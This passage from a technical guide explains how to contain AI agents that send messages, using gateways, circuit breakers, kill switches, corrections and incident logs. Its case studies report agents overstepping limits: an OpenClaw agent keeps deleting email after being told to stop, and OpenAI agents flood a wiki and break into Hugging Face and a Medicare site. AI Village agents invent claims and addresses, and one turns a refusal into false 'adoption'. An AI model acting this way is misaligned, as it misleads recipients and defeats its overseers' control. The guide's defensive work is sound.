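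The support company can put most of these protections in its gateway, which handles incoming email as well as outgoing. When a message arrives, the gateway could proceed as follows:

1. If the message is a bounce or an absence notice, record it and send no reply.
2. If it has an automatic label but contains a real request, pass it to a member of staff.
3. If the agent has already sent eight messages in the thread, pass the thread to staff. Any messages the agent sends through other channels count too.
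4. Otherwise, let the agent reply, but only to the person who wrote. Add the "auto-replied" label in the gateway, so the agent can't leave it out.

The second step will become a burden as more customers use assistants such as Muse and Dots. If staff can't keep up, the company could let the agent send two or three replies to a labeled message before passing the thread on. The company can also detect unlabeled programs by their speed, since a customer who answers four long emails within seconds of receiving them is probably using one.

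For announcements, the agent should send separate messages or use blind copies, so that a customer who replies to all reaches only the company. Blind copies should also draw fewer out-of-office replies, because under RFC 3834 the programs that send them should not answer unless the recipient's address appears in the message. Separate messages are usually better, since the gateway can stop halfway through a list of 500, whereas a message with 500 blind copies leaves all at once. Neither method suits colleagues who need to see one another's answers, so for them the cap on replies has to limit the spread.

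Large internal lists should accept mail only from a few named people, and the agent should not be one of them. A moderator can review messages from anyone else before they go out. The Bedlam DL3 storm would not have happened if employees had been able to receive the list's mail but not send to it. The restriction must also cover replies and automatic notices, since such notices made up most of the 2006 storm.

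The gateway should also hold for approval any message in which an agent passes an incoming claim, instruction or link to third parties. The rule on large audiences would already have caught Ash's warning, because the warning went to more than 20 recipients. But the approval request has to reach the real owner. Ash accepted an impostor as its owner after the impostor changed a display name and opened a new private channel. The gateway could have checked the permanent ID that Discord gives each user.

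None of these rules can stop a customer from posting a screenshot or forwarding an email. But the company can make some messages less useful to other people, for example by tying each discount code to one account. Then if the agent sends codes to the 55 customers by mistake, their friends can't use them.

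## Stopping the agent automatically when signs of failure appear

Rate limits and budgets apply all the time, but a circuit breaker halts the agent only when a measured sign of failure crosses a threshold, such as three of the last 20 emails coming back undelivered. It works even when nobody is watching the agent, and it can catch some faults that stay within every other limit.

### From failing servers to faulty senders

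The name comes from the switch that cuts the power when an electrical circuit draws too much current. Michael Nygard, a software engineer, popularized a software version in his 2007 book *Release It!*. Suppose a shopping site asks a payment service to approve each purchase, and the payment service starts to fail. If the site keeps sending requests, its own pages hang while they wait for answers, and the extra load makes it harder for the payment service to recover. A circuit breaker between the two has three states:

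- While it is closed, requests pass through as usual and the breaker counts the failures. If they reach a threshold, it opens.
- While it is open, it refuses every request immediately. After a set time, perhaps a minute, it becomes half-open.
- While it is half-open, it lets a trial request through. If the request succeeds, the breaker closes. If not, it opens again and the wait restarts.

While Nygard's breaker protects a struggling service from the programs that call it, an agent's breaker has to protect recipients from the agent, which changes what counts as a failure. When a payment service breaks, the caller gets an error or a timeout within seconds. But a mail server accepts an email with the wrong refund deadline without returning an error, so the gateway has to look for signs of failure in returned mail, complaints and replies, some of which arrive hours later.

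The half-open state, in which a circuit breaker lets a few trial requests through, needs the biggest change. An overloaded service often recovers when callers stop sending requests, so trying again after a minute makes sense. A bad prompt will still be bad after a minute, and each trial message goes to a real person, so an agent's breaker should stay open until somebody has looked for the cause.

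### Signals the gateway can measure

| Signal | Faults it can catch | Faults it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Bounces | Invented, outdated or garbled addresses | Any bad message to a real address |
| Spam complaints | Unwanted mail to many people | Errors that readers believe |
| Replies asking the agent to stop | Repeated or intrusive messages | Messages that people ignore or delete |
| Near-duplicate texts | Loops and repeated retries | Loops in which the agent rewords each message |
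| Volume compared with the usual level | Runaway tasks and lost filters | Faults in an ordinary number of messages |

None of these signals would reveal the wrong refund deadline, so staff still need to read a sample of the messages.

The gateway can find near-duplicates by listing every run of three consecutive words in each of two messages, then dividing the number of runs they share by the number that appear in either. Identical messages score 1 and unrelated ones score close to 0. The gateway might halt the agent if it sends one person three messages and every pair scores above 0.8. If the agent rewords its messages, comparing the links, amounts and order numbers in them works better. Approved templates, such as payment reminders, need an exemption because their messages are meant to look alike.

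When someone asks the agent to stop, all messages to that person should end immediately, whether or not the breaker has opened. If three different people ask within a day, the breaker should open. The gateway should count people, not replies, or one angry customer could shut down the agent by writing three times. A separate model or a member of staff has to read the replies, because the agent may misunderstand them.

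### The thresholds at Amazon and Gmail

Email providers' published figures for bounces and complaints are a useful starting point. The table combines those in AWS's *Amazon SES Sending review process FAQs* and Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ* as of late summer 2026.

| Measure | Advised level | What happens above it |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon SES, bounces | Below 2% | Review at 5%, possible pause in sending at 10% |
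| Amazon SES, complaints | Below 0.1% | Review at 0.1%, possible pause at 0.5% |
| Gmail, spam reports | Below 0.1%, and never 0.3% | Worse delivery, and above 0.3% no help from Google with delivery problems |

SES counts only permanent failures, such as a nonexistent address, and ignores full mailboxes. It also calculates the rates over a "representative volume" of each customer's mail instead of a fixed period, so a company can't reproduce them exactly. Google calculates its rate daily. A bulk sender that exceeds 0.3% has to stay below it for seven days in a row before Google will help again.

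Google defines a bulk sender as one that sends about 5,000 or more messages to personal Gmail accounts within 24 hours, and the label is permanent. The support agent in the running example sends at most 320 emails on an ordinary day. But if it sent one announcement to all 40,000 customers in a day, and an eighth of them used Gmail, the company would become a bulk sender.

These percentages are too coarse for an agent that sends little mail. On a day with 320 emails, a single complaint is already 0.3%. Opening the breaker at two complaints in a day is more practical. If the agent's usual rate were exactly 0.1%, this would cause a false alarm on about one in 24 days with that many emails. AWS warns that for every person who complains, dozens of others may have disliked the message without reporting it.

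The providers may respond too late to protect the recipients. AWS usually lets a customer under review keep sending while it fixes the problem, although it may pause an account immediately in a serious case. AWS's *How do I avoid Amazon SES email high bounce rates?* therefore recommends alarms that pause sending automatically when either rate passes a threshold. The company can set those thresholds well below the levels at which AWS would act.

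### AI Village's 300 emails

AI Village, a project of the nonprofit Sage, gives AI agents their own computers, email accounts and a group chat, and sets them open-ended goals. In the autumn of 2025, one goal was to reduce global poverty as much as they could. Claude Opus 4.1 built a tool for checking whether someone qualifies for benefits, and four Claude agents began emailing charities about it. They also wrote to games journalists and podcast hosts for another goal, creating a popular daily puzzle.

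Tekofsky reports in *What Do We Tell the Humans?* that the four agents tried to send about 300 emails in two weeks. Most contained factual errors or made-up claims. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. One agent, Sonnet 3.7, tried to work out why nobody was answering.

Heifer International was the only charity that answered. It turned the tool down twice, in separate replies to Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 reasoned that the refusal showed Heifer had read and reviewed the tool. It told the other agents that Heifer had declined the tool but had also "validated" it, and called this "social proof".

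The claim became stronger as the agents repeated it. Sonnet 4.5 wrote that a senior director at Heifer had tested the tool, and Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted it. Opus 4.1 had understood its own refusal correctly, and its notes contained both that refusal and Sonnet's version, but it still told people that Heifer was deploying the tool globally. Tekofsky found no sign in the agents' written reasoning that they intended to lie, and suggests that they held two contradictory beliefs without noticing.

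Most of the agents wrote accurate puzzle emails at first but began to make things up after five to ten of them, without any misleading reply to set off the errors. Haiku claimed that major healthcare organizations had deployed the game, and Sonnet 3.7 invented testimonials from teachers.

On Christmas Day the agents' new goal was to do random acts of kindness. Within half an hour, Claude Opus 4.5 sent unsolicited thanks to three well-known programmers, Anders Hejlsberg, Guido van Rossum and Rob Pike. Pike responded with a furious public post. In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, Willison (2025) reconstructed the events from the project's public records. The agent had confirmed that Pike's email had gone out by checking that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59.

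Until after Christmas, the organizers had not told the agents to avoid sending unsolicited email. Tekofsky's article, dated November 21, now mentions the instruction, which makes it look as if the agents disobeyed it. But the line was missing when Willison quoted the same passage on December 26. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of AI Village, then replied to Willison that the team had added the instruction "for today's run" and probably should have done so when the agents started writing to charities.

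### Three bounces in twenty emails

Suppose the four agents had shared a breaker that stopped them all once three of the last 20 emails had bounced. If 36 of the 300 emails arrived, 88% bounced, and the third bounce would have come after three or four emails on average. Even if only half had bounced, the breaker would almost certainly have stopped the campaign within its first 20 emails, because the chance of fewer than three bounces in that many emails would have been about 1 in 5,000.

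This assumes that bounces come back promptly. Some mail servers accept messages for any address at their domain, real or not, which would delay the alarm. A company should also make its agents send slowly enough for the bounces to arrive, since an agent that sends 5 emails a second can send hundreds before the third bounce comes back.

The breaker must also stay closed when nothing is wrong. If each email bounces with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of at least three bounces in 20 emails is

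1 − (1 − p)^20 − 20p(1 − p)^19 − 190p²(1 − p)^18

For a healthy sender with 2% bounces, this is about 0.7%. The table compares that figure with those for other thresholds and for a fault that makes 10% of addresses bad.

| Breaker opens at | 2% of emails bounce | 10% bounce | 50% bounce |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 20 | 6.0% | 61% | More than 99.9% |
| 3 in 20 | 0.7% | 32% | More than 99.9% |
| 4 in 20 | 0.06% | 13% | 99.9% |

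The 0.7% chance applies to a single check, but the gateway checks the last 20 emails after every send. A sender with 2% bounces would therefore trip the breaker on about one in four days with 320 emails. The support agent mostly answers people who have just written to it, so its bounce rate should be lower. At 0.5%, a false alarm would occur on only about one such day in 160.

The same breaker would have missed the Christmas emails, because the agent sent them to real addresses. Three messages in half an hour is not an unusual volume. Comparing the texts probably wouldn't have helped either, because the email to Pike described his own career. Pike complained on a social network, so no mail gateway would have counted his complaint. Holding messages to new recipients for approval would have stopped all three.

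Willison's broader objection is that AI Village was wrong to focus on the agents' mistakes, because the real problem was letting them write to strangers without human review. A breaker doesn't solve that problem, because people can only complain or ask the agent to stop after they have received an unwanted message. Willison also points out that an agent with free use of a computer could open a new webmail account if it lost its old one. To prevent that, the gateway has to control the agent's access to the web as well as to its mailbox.

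### Alerts on combined activity

Some faults are visible only across many tasks. Malhotra's team at Anthropic has an agent that investigates failed software tests, and the team tracks how many investigations it opens each hour. One morning the number rose well above its usual level, and an alert paged the engineer on call. Each investigation looked reasonable because a test had failed, but together they showed that one infrastructure fault was making dozens of tests fail with the same error. The team told the agent to look for a shared cause before opening separate investigations, and it did so when the pattern came back.

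Malhotra's alert notifies a person but does not stop the agent, and he warns that an alert nobody sees is useless. For a spike in volume, an alert is often better than an automatic stop, because volume can rise for legitimate reasons. If a delivery company loses a truck, its support agent may get 200 queries in a morning, and stopping the agent would leave customers without answers when they most want them.

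The alert needs a baseline for each channel and time of day. If the support agent's busiest ordinary hour had 40 messages, an alert at 50 an hour is reasonable at noon, but ten might be suspicious at 3 a.m. The threshold can be very low on a quiet channel. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that OpenAI agents made roughly 17,000 posts in 2026 on a German wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, reports more than 15,000 edits over about two months.

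### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million in 2012 when a faulty program sent millions of unwanted orders in about 45 minutes. The program was ordinary automation, not an AI agent. The fullest account is *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets.

Knight had updated its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. It installed the update in stages, but a technician missed one of the eight servers and nobody checked. That server still had code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The old code originally stopped sending orders once it had filled a customer's order, but a change in 2005 disabled that feature. On August 1, 2012, incoming orders activated the old code. It produced 4 million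 trades from 212 customer orders.

Knight had a warning before the market opened. Between 8:01 and 9:30 that morning, an internal system sent a group of staff 97 emails that named the router and the error. Knight had not designed those emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

When trading began, senior staff at Knight saw a huge position building up in an account with a $2 million limit. Nothing connected that limit to the router, so the orders kept going out. Knight ended up with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, which built up at an average of almost $2.5 million a second. At that pace, an automatic stop tied to the limit would have halted the router within about a second. Knight had automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies, but not for the router.

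Staff had to rely on a monitoring screen that didn't show the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy. They also tried to repair the router while it was still sending orders. In one attempt, they removed the new software from the seven servers where it was working correctly, which activated the old code on those servers too and made the problem worse. A breaker would have stopped new orders while they looked for the cause and tested a repair.

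The SEC suggested a simple check that Knight lacked, comparing the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. The support agent's gateway can do the same with replies and customer messages. Suppose the agent normally sends about one reply per message. If it receives 20 messages in an hour but sends 60 replies, the breaker should open. The lost delivery truck would not trip it, because messages and replies would rise together.

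### What the market access rule requires

The SEC already had a rule meant to prevent such failures. It adopted the market access rule in November 2010, and most of it had applied since July 2011 to brokers that send orders directly to exchanges. The text, in the SEC's *Market Access Rule 15c3-5*, requires these brokers to have controls reasonably designed to:

- reject orders that would take a customer, or the broker itself, past a credit or capital limit set in advance
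- reject orders whose price or size is out of bounds, either singly or over a short period, and orders that look like duplicates
- block orders that would break other regulations, and keep unauthorized people out of the trading systems
- give surveillance staff immediate reports of completed trades

The broker must keep direct control of its financial limits and review the whole system at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that it complies. The SEC's *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Risk Management Controls* (2014) adds that the checks must be automated if carrying out a trade involves any electronic system. The broker should also be able to explain why it chose each limit.

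Much of this carries over to an agent that sends messages. The capital limit resembles an action budget, and the test for duplicates resembles the comparison of messages. The SEC's staff also say that a broker with separate controls for several exchanges has to coordinate them. Similarly, a company has to coordinate the limits on its agent's email, texts and chat.

Knight's controls failed even though its staff had reviewed them before the rule took effect and concluded that they complied. The review mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they functioned, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. Knight later paid $12 million to settle the charges, in what the SEC (2013) called its first enforcement action under the rule. A company reviewing its agent's limits should start from possible faults, such as a lost filter or a loop, and ask which control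 would stop each one.

### Whether a halt can make things worse

Stock exchanges also have circuit breakers that halt the whole market. In the United States, trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 index falls 7% in a day, for another 15 if the fall reaches 13%, and for the rest of the day at 20%. Some economists object that these halts can cause the panic they are meant to prevent. In this "magnet effect", investors who fear that a halt will trap them may sell early, which pushes the market toward the threshold.

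*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) supports it with a mathematical model and trading data. The data covered S&P 500 futures from 2013 to 2020 (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). As the market neared a threshold, prices swung more widely, further falls became more likely and trading increased. In China, a breaker with a tighter threshold of 5% halted the market on two of its first four days in January 2016, and regulators quickly abolished it.

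By contrast, *Is There a Magnet Effect of Rule-Based Circuit Breakers* (Clapham, 2018) examined 3,271 short halts on two European exchanges and found that trading slowed as prices approached the limit. The World Federation of Exchanges reported in a press release, *New Research Finds Circuit Breakers Effective as Tools to Manage Volatility*, that traders also held back just before the four US halts of March 2020. The federation represents exchanges, which run these breakers, so it has an interest in the result.

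The March 2020 halts are also weak evidence, because three of them came within six minutes of the market's opening. The *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021), written by a group of exchanges and their advisers, concluded that the halts appeared to have calmed the market. The SEC found the evidence of a calming effect inconclusive in its *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of a Proposed Rule Change* (2022), though it saw no apparent harm. The magnet effect may well depend on the kind of halt, since Clapham studied brief interruptions and Chen and Petukhov's team studied halts of the entire market.

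A magnet effect occurs only when participants know that a halt is near and gain by acting first. An agent usually gains nothing by rushing, but one trying hard to finish a task might speed up if it learned that the breaker was about to stop it. The token bucket limits such a rush. The agent should be shown its message budget, but there is no reason to show it how close it is to the breaker's threshold.

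The advice on thresholds is more directly useful. Hui Chen, one of the researchers, told Vereckey that a threshold should allow for how much a market normally moves, and that regulators should look for direct evidence of disorder instead of relying on price alone. For an agent, that means basing thresholds on its own logs and giving more weight to bounces and complaints than to volume.

A fixed number can also become too strict over time. The first US market breakers measured falls in points. By October 1997, when one first halted trading, its 350-point threshold was a fall of only 4.5%. The market reopened after half an hour and fell to the next threshold. Regulators then switched to percentages. If the support agent's mail tripled to 960 emails a day, a breaker that opened at two complaints would cause a false alarm on about one day in four instead of one in 24.

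### When the breaker opens

Once a signal crosses its threshold, the gateway has to stop every channel together. In March 2020 the US halts stopped more than 9,000 stocks in time, but about 5,000 options trades still went through and were later void. Nobody can void an email, so the gateway should also hold the messages already in its own queues. For the support agent, the rest of the procedure could be:

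1. The gateway pages a named member of staff, and a second one if the first doesn't respond within ten minutes. An email to a shared mailbox is not enough, as Knight found.
2. Customers who write in get a fixed notice that a person will reply. Password resets and security warnings continue through a separate system.
3. The member of staff reads the last 20 messages and whatever set off the breaker, and looks for the cause. Nobody changes the agent until it has stopped sending.
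4. After a repair, the breaker becomes half-open. The agent first writes to staff accounts, then to 29 customers, and someone reads each message before it goes out.
5. If the signal doesn't return, a person closes the breaker. Staff then sort through the held messages and discard any that are wrong or out of date.

As in a canary release, if a fault affects one message in ten, a trial of 29 messages has about a 95% chance of including at least one faulty message, while Nygard's single trial request has only a 10% chance. The trial also has to last long enough for bounces and complaints to come back. If the gateway released all the held messages at once, it could send dozens of stale replies and trip the breaker again.

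The breaker also depends on receiving bounce reports. If a changed password cuts the gateway off from them, it will count no bounces, just as it would if every message were delivered. The company can check for this every morning by sending a message that is certain to bounce. AWS has a mailbox simulator for such tests. If no bounce comes back, the gateway should treat the missing report as a failure and page someone.

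## Stopping by hand, correcting the error and rehearsing both

A circuit breaker responds only to signs of failure that someone thought to measure. For any other fault, a person has to stop the agent and correct the error for everyone it reached. Both jobs are hard to work out for the first time during an emergency.

### Summer Yue's run to her computer

In February 2026 Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, tried and failed to use her phone to stop an OpenClaw agent that was deleting her email. She had used the agent for weeks on a small test inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and waited for her approval. She then gave it the same instructions for her real inbox. By her account, the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and the condensed record left out the instruction to wait.

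Willison (2026) describes the screenshot Yue posted. At 6:00 p.m. Yue asked the agent what it was doing. She told it not to do that at 6:01 and to stop at 6:02, and at 6:03 she wrote "STOP OPENCLAW". The agent kept issuing commands, including one to trash everything older than February 15 that was not on its list of emails to keep. Yue ran to the Mac mini, the small desktop computer running the agent, and shut down all its processes. By then the agent had trashed or archived hundreds of emails, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

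It is unclear whether the model read her messages and carried on, or the surrounding software held them until the model finished its current work. Yue was not sure of the cause either. Before the incident she had deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files, but she said afterward that she might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

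When Yue later asked the agent whether it remembered her instruction, the agent said that it did and that it had violated the instruction. This reply is weak evidence against her compaction theory, because her question repeated the instruction and models often agree with an accusation. The agent also saved a rule about getting approval first to its memory. A saved rule may survive compaction better than a chat message, but the agent might still not follow it.

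The agent sent nothing to anyone else, so the case is evidence about stopping an agent, not about fan-out. But a similar delay would matter a great deal for an agent that sends email. At 5 emails a second, the support agent in the running example would send 900 in the three minutes between Yue's first message and her last, or at most 23 with its token bucket.

### What a kill switch needs

Yue's messages could work only if the agent read and obeyed them, and a kill switch must not depend on that. For the support agent, a switch in the gateway could start this procedure:

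1. The gateway refuses every new tool call, on all channels.
2. It freezes the messages in its own queues. Staff cancel any that the agent has scheduled with outside services.
3. Staff revoke the agent's passwords, API keys and access tokens.
4. They end its processes, including sub-agents, scheduled jobs and any program that would restart it automatically.
5. They watch the email provider's count of sent messages for ten minutes to confirm that it has stopped rising.

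Yue did only the fourth step, which was enough because her agent ran on one computer that she could reach. If an agent runs on a cloud service, or in fifty copies, staff need a switch that stops every copy and works from a phone outside the office network. They should log in to it with an account the agent can't use.

Revoking the agent's credentials protects against a copy of the agent that nobody knew about, or a channel that bypasses the gateway. It may not take effect immediately, because some services check only a token's signature and expiry time. Tokens that expire after a few minutes shorten the delay. Staff need their own credentials for sending corrections, or revoking the agent's will lock them out too.

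The switch may not stop emails that are already queued at another service. Suppose the gateway passes 600 emails to a sending service, which delivers 5 a second. If someone presses the switch 20 seconds later, 500 emails are still waiting, and the service may have no way to cancel them. The gateway should therefore keep the queue itself and hand over each email only when it is due to be sent.

Staff may also hesitate to press the switch. The company can make this easier by letting any employee stop the agent without asking permission and requiring two people to restart it. A false alarm does little harm, since the support agent's customers get a notice that a person will reply. The agent should stay off while staff look for the cause, to avoid a repair like Knight Capital's.

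### Hawaii's 38 minutes

On January 13, 2018, Hawaii's emergency agency falsely warned the state of an incoming ballistic missile. Human error in an automated system caused the alert, and no AI agent was involved. Staff stopped the alert within minutes but took 38 minutes to send a correction through the same system.

*False Ballistic Missile Alert Investigation for January 13, 2018* (Oliveira, 2018) gives the most detailed account. Oliveira, a retired general, investigated the alert for the state of Hawaii. A night-shift supervisor ran a missile drill during the shift change. He played a recorded message over the phone that began and ended with "EXERCISE, EXERCISE, EXERCISE" but also contained the words "This is not a drill." One officer later said he had heard only the second phrase. The alert software listed the test alert and the real one in the same menu. The officer chose the real one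 and clicked yes at the confirmation prompt.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:07 a.m. | The alert reaches phones, including those of the agency's own staff |
| 8:09 | Staff tell the county authorities that there is no missile |
| 8:13 | Staff cancel the alert, which keeps it from reaching more phones |
| 8:20 | The agency posts a correction on Twitter |
| 8:26 | An employee calls FEMA, the federal emergency agency, and doesn't get through |
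| 8:30 | FEMA agrees that the agency can use the code it has chosen for the correction |
| 8:32 | The employee logs in to the alert system and begins drafting the correction |
| 8:45 | The correction reaches phones, radio and television |

The cancellation at 8:13 sent nothing to people who already had the alert. The agency's software had no ready-made message for a false alarm, and its missile checklist had no step for one. The employee called FEMA because the agency wrongly believed it had to consult FEMA before issuing the correction. That took about four minutes. Writing and sending the message took another 13.

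Hara (2018) concluded in *All-Hazards Preparedness Improvement Action Plan and Report*, a review ordered by the governor, that the delay happened mainly because there was no system for responding to a false alert. The checklist also left out the agency's press officer. According to the Honolulu Star-Advertiser, the governor learned of the error within two minutes, but his office took another 17 minutes to put out a message because he didn't know his Twitter password.

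The agency had practiced the missile checklist 26 times. On January 13 the drill was meant to end after the seventh of its 20 steps, with the alert sent and the building secured. The agency's planners had already seen the need for an "all clear" message. Oliveira found that the delay would not have happened if the agency had prepared one in the previous two months.

The Hawaii Emergency Management Agency added an "all clear" option 11 days after its false missile alert. According to MPR News (2018), it also created a template for corrections and began requiring two qualified officers to approve every alert and test. Previously, only some shifts had required two people for a missile alert, and the software did not enforce the rule.

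The two-person rule would probably have worked better than Oliveira's recommendation to make the confirmation question state that the alert was real, because an officer who believed a missile was coming would still have clicked yes. Nicole McGinnis of the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) told senators that the officer who sent the alert was the only person who believed the threat was real, and that requiring a second officer's approval would therefore have prevented the alert (McGinnis (2018), in *Hawaii False Missile Alert*).

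### Sending a correction

The FCC recommended that agencies correct a false alert over the same systems that carried it. The same principle suits an agent's messages, because someone who received a wrong text may never look at the company's website. For the support agent, the procedure could be:

1. Compile the list of everyone reached from the gateway's log and the provider's delivery records. Don't ask the agent for the list or rely on the one it was meant to use. Include people who received a copy through a group address.
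2. Choose the fixed template for corrections and fill in the details. A person should write this text, since the agent may still have the fault.
3. Have a second person check the text and recipients, then send five copies and read them as they arrive.
4. Send the rest as separate messages, from the same address and by the same channel as the error.
5. Post the correction publicly if people may have forwarded the original.

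The message should give the false statement, the true one and anything the recipient has to do. For a wrong refund deadline, it could read: "Our email this morning gave the wrong date for refund requests. The correct deadline is March 14. If you have already sent your request, you don't need to do anything." If the deadline has already passed, the company may do better to honor the date it gave.

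Some errors don't merit a correction. If customers received the same newsletter twice, an apology would be a third unwanted email.

The agent's limits can block a correction. If a fault had reached 10,500 customers before the company added its token bucket, sending the correction through that bucket would take more than a week. Corrections therefore need a separate allowance that only staff can use, and they should be exempt from the per-recipient caps.

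The provider's limit matters too if the agent and staff share an account. Suppose the provider allows Q messages a day, the agent can send at most A, and a fault goes unnoticed for d days, including the day someone finds it. Up to dA people may need a correction, and the agent may already have used A of that day's allowance. To correct everything the same day, the company needs

A + dA ≤ Q, or A ≤ Q/(d + 1)

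Gmail allows 2,000 messages a day, so with the support agent capped at 400, staff can correct four days of faulty messages in one day. With a cap of 1,000, they could correct only one day's messages and would have no capacity left for other mail. Sending corrections from a second account with a different provider is safer, as it is for urgent mail.

### What can still be recalled

| Message | Can the company withdraw it? |
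|---|---|
| Email the gateway is still holding | Yes |
| Email delivered to a colleague on the same Microsoft system | Often, through Outlook's recall feature |
| Post in the company's Slack | Usually, by deleting it, but email notifications remain |
| WhatsApp message | For about two days, though the recipient may have read it |
| Public social post | Only the original, not screenshots or copies |
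| Email delivered to another organization | No |

Gmail's "undo send" works by holding the email for up to 30 seconds before sending it. This applies only to emails sent from Gmail's own screens, so an agent that sends through the programming interface gets no delay unless the gateway adds one.

A longer delay can offer much more protection, but only if someone is watching the queue, as with the approval rule. In the original example, with no rate limit, the agent ran for 35 minutes and sent 10,500 emails. If the gateway had held each email for ten minutes and someone had noticed the fault just as quickly, only the 7,500 emails from the first 25 minutes would have left. But if the company learns of errors from customers' replies, those replies will also arrive ten minutes later, and the delay will save nobody.

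Deleting a message doesn't correct what people have already read, as Hawaii's cancellation showed. Staff who delete a mistaken Slack message should post a correction in the same channel.

### Telling other organizations

An agent's error can affect organizations that never received a message from it. A company may have to tell a customer that the agent disclosed their details to someone else, or warn another business that the agent has been making false claims in that business's name.

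In 2026, OpenAI began a broad review of its models' activities after they accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, according to Reuters' *OpenAI Alerts More Than 100 Groups About Rogue AI Agent Activity* (2026). By September 26 it had notified more than 100 organizations. According to Zahn's *OpenAI has notified over 100 organizations about its own AI agents*, the company sends a notice when a model has bypassed security controls without authorization or disrupted a service. Notices cover five kinds of case, including unwanted posts on other people's websites. A notice doesn't necessarily mean that the agent saw private information.

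OpenAI also decided to notify organizations in doubtful cases, such as when it is unclear whether data was meant to be public. This creates some false alarms, but the affected organization can often settle the question more easily than OpenAI can.

The Australian government was among those who learned late. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a Medicare statistics website on June 19, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from emails and texts released to parliament:

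| Date | Event | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| June 19 | The agent breaks into the website | 0 |
| August 12 | OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident by this date | 54 |
| September 10 | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible | 83 |
| September 11 | The agency's security team sees the email | 84 |
| September 19 | The prime minister's office has been told | 92 |

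The first 54 days are partly excusable, because OpenAI found the incident in a review of billions of agent runs. The next 29 are harder to justify. The email then went to an inbox for security tips from the public, where nobody saw it for almost 36 hours. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese objected to both the delay and the use of a generic address, according to the Associated Press's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026). The government also added to the delay, since its own staff took more than a week to pass on the warning.

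OpenAI's email described what the agent had done and offered a briefing and supporting evidence, but officials were not confident they understood the breach until a technical briefing on September 22. A company in this position should phone a named security contact as well as write, ask for confirmation, and try someone more senior if none comes within a day. It can send the notice before the investigation ends, as long as the notice separates what the company has confirmed from what it is still checking.

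If an agent exposes personal data covered by the GDPR, the European Union's privacy law, the company generally has 72 hours after learning of the breach to tell the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk.

### Which records to keep

Corrections and notices depend on records made before anyone knew there was a problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends keeping three kinds of information.

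Activity logs should contain every input to and output from the model and the software around it, including prompts, web pages, the model's written reasoning and its actions, all with times and session identifiers. System documentation should identify the exact model and version and list every change to them. Tool records should include what the agent tried to do with each tool, how it got access, any errors, and the tool's state before and after.

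The researchers divide the causes of incidents into the system's design, the circumstances it was working in, and errors in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. Yue's case shows why the logs need so much detail. Copies of the agent's record from before and after compaction would show whether the summary dropped her instruction. If the summary kept it, the agent failed to follow it, and a better summary would not prevent the next incident.

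Ezell and colleagues caution that a model's written reasoning doesn't always reflect how it reached its answer. They illustrate their proposed framework with public information about a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot, but they don't test whether investigators who have all these records find causes more reliably.

For an agent that sends messages, the gateway should also save the final text, the full list of recipients, the provider's message number, the delivery result and any approval. The agent must not be able to edit or delete these records.

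Complete logs contain a lot of private information, so the company can't keep everything forever. Ezell and colleagues suggest storing full logs for a standard period, such as Anthropic's default of 30 days, and extending it when something needs investigation. But OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare breach, and a company with a 30-day limit would have deleted the evidence by then. One compromise is to delete prompts and reasoning after a few months but keep the shorter list of messages and recipients for a year.

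### Rehearsing a failure

A rehearsal lets the company measure how well its controls work instead of guessing. It needs a separate copy of the agent and gateway, with test addresses in place of all real recipients. The copy should have no credentials for real accounts, so that a real address left in by mistake can't turn the exercise into an incident, as one wrong menu choice did in Hawaii.

Yue's case shows that test data should be as large as the real data, so the support company needs 40,000 test addresses and some very long customer conversations.

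Staff then introduce one fault at a time and compare the number of emails in the test inboxes with a maximum they wrote down beforehand.

| Fault | How to create it | Planned maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Empty filter | Make the step that selects customers return nothing | 0 |
| Duplicated list | Enter each of the 60 customers in a reminder run twice | 60 |
| Loop | Have a test customer ask the same question after every reply | 8 |
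| Lost instruction | Remove "wait for approval" from the agent's summary before it sends a notice to 500 people | 0 |

These figures come from the support agent's limits. The gateway should reject the empty selection, detect the duplicate reminders, end the conversation after eight messages and hold the large notice even if the agent has lost the instruction. If 80 emails arrive in the test with the duplicated list, the duplicate check failed and the task's budget stopped the run.

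Each test is worth repeating with the first control switched off, to check that the next one works. For example, with the check for empty selections off, the reminder run should stop at 80. Each test also needs repeating because an agent may behave differently each time. If a fault gets past the controls in one run out of ten, ten tests have about a 35% chance of missing it. Running 29 tests, as with the trial messages after a halt, is better because it lowers that chance to about 5%.

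Another exercise tests the staff. With the budgets and circuit breaker off, someone starts a runaway task in the test copy and waits for the people on duty to notice it and press the kill switch. The company estimated that noticing would take 30 minutes and stopping 5, which would let 55 messages through the token bucket. If 75 arrive, either staff took 20 minutes longer than planned or some messages bypassed the bucket. The company can tell which from the gateway's log. Running the exercise once at night gives a much better figure for detection time than guessing.

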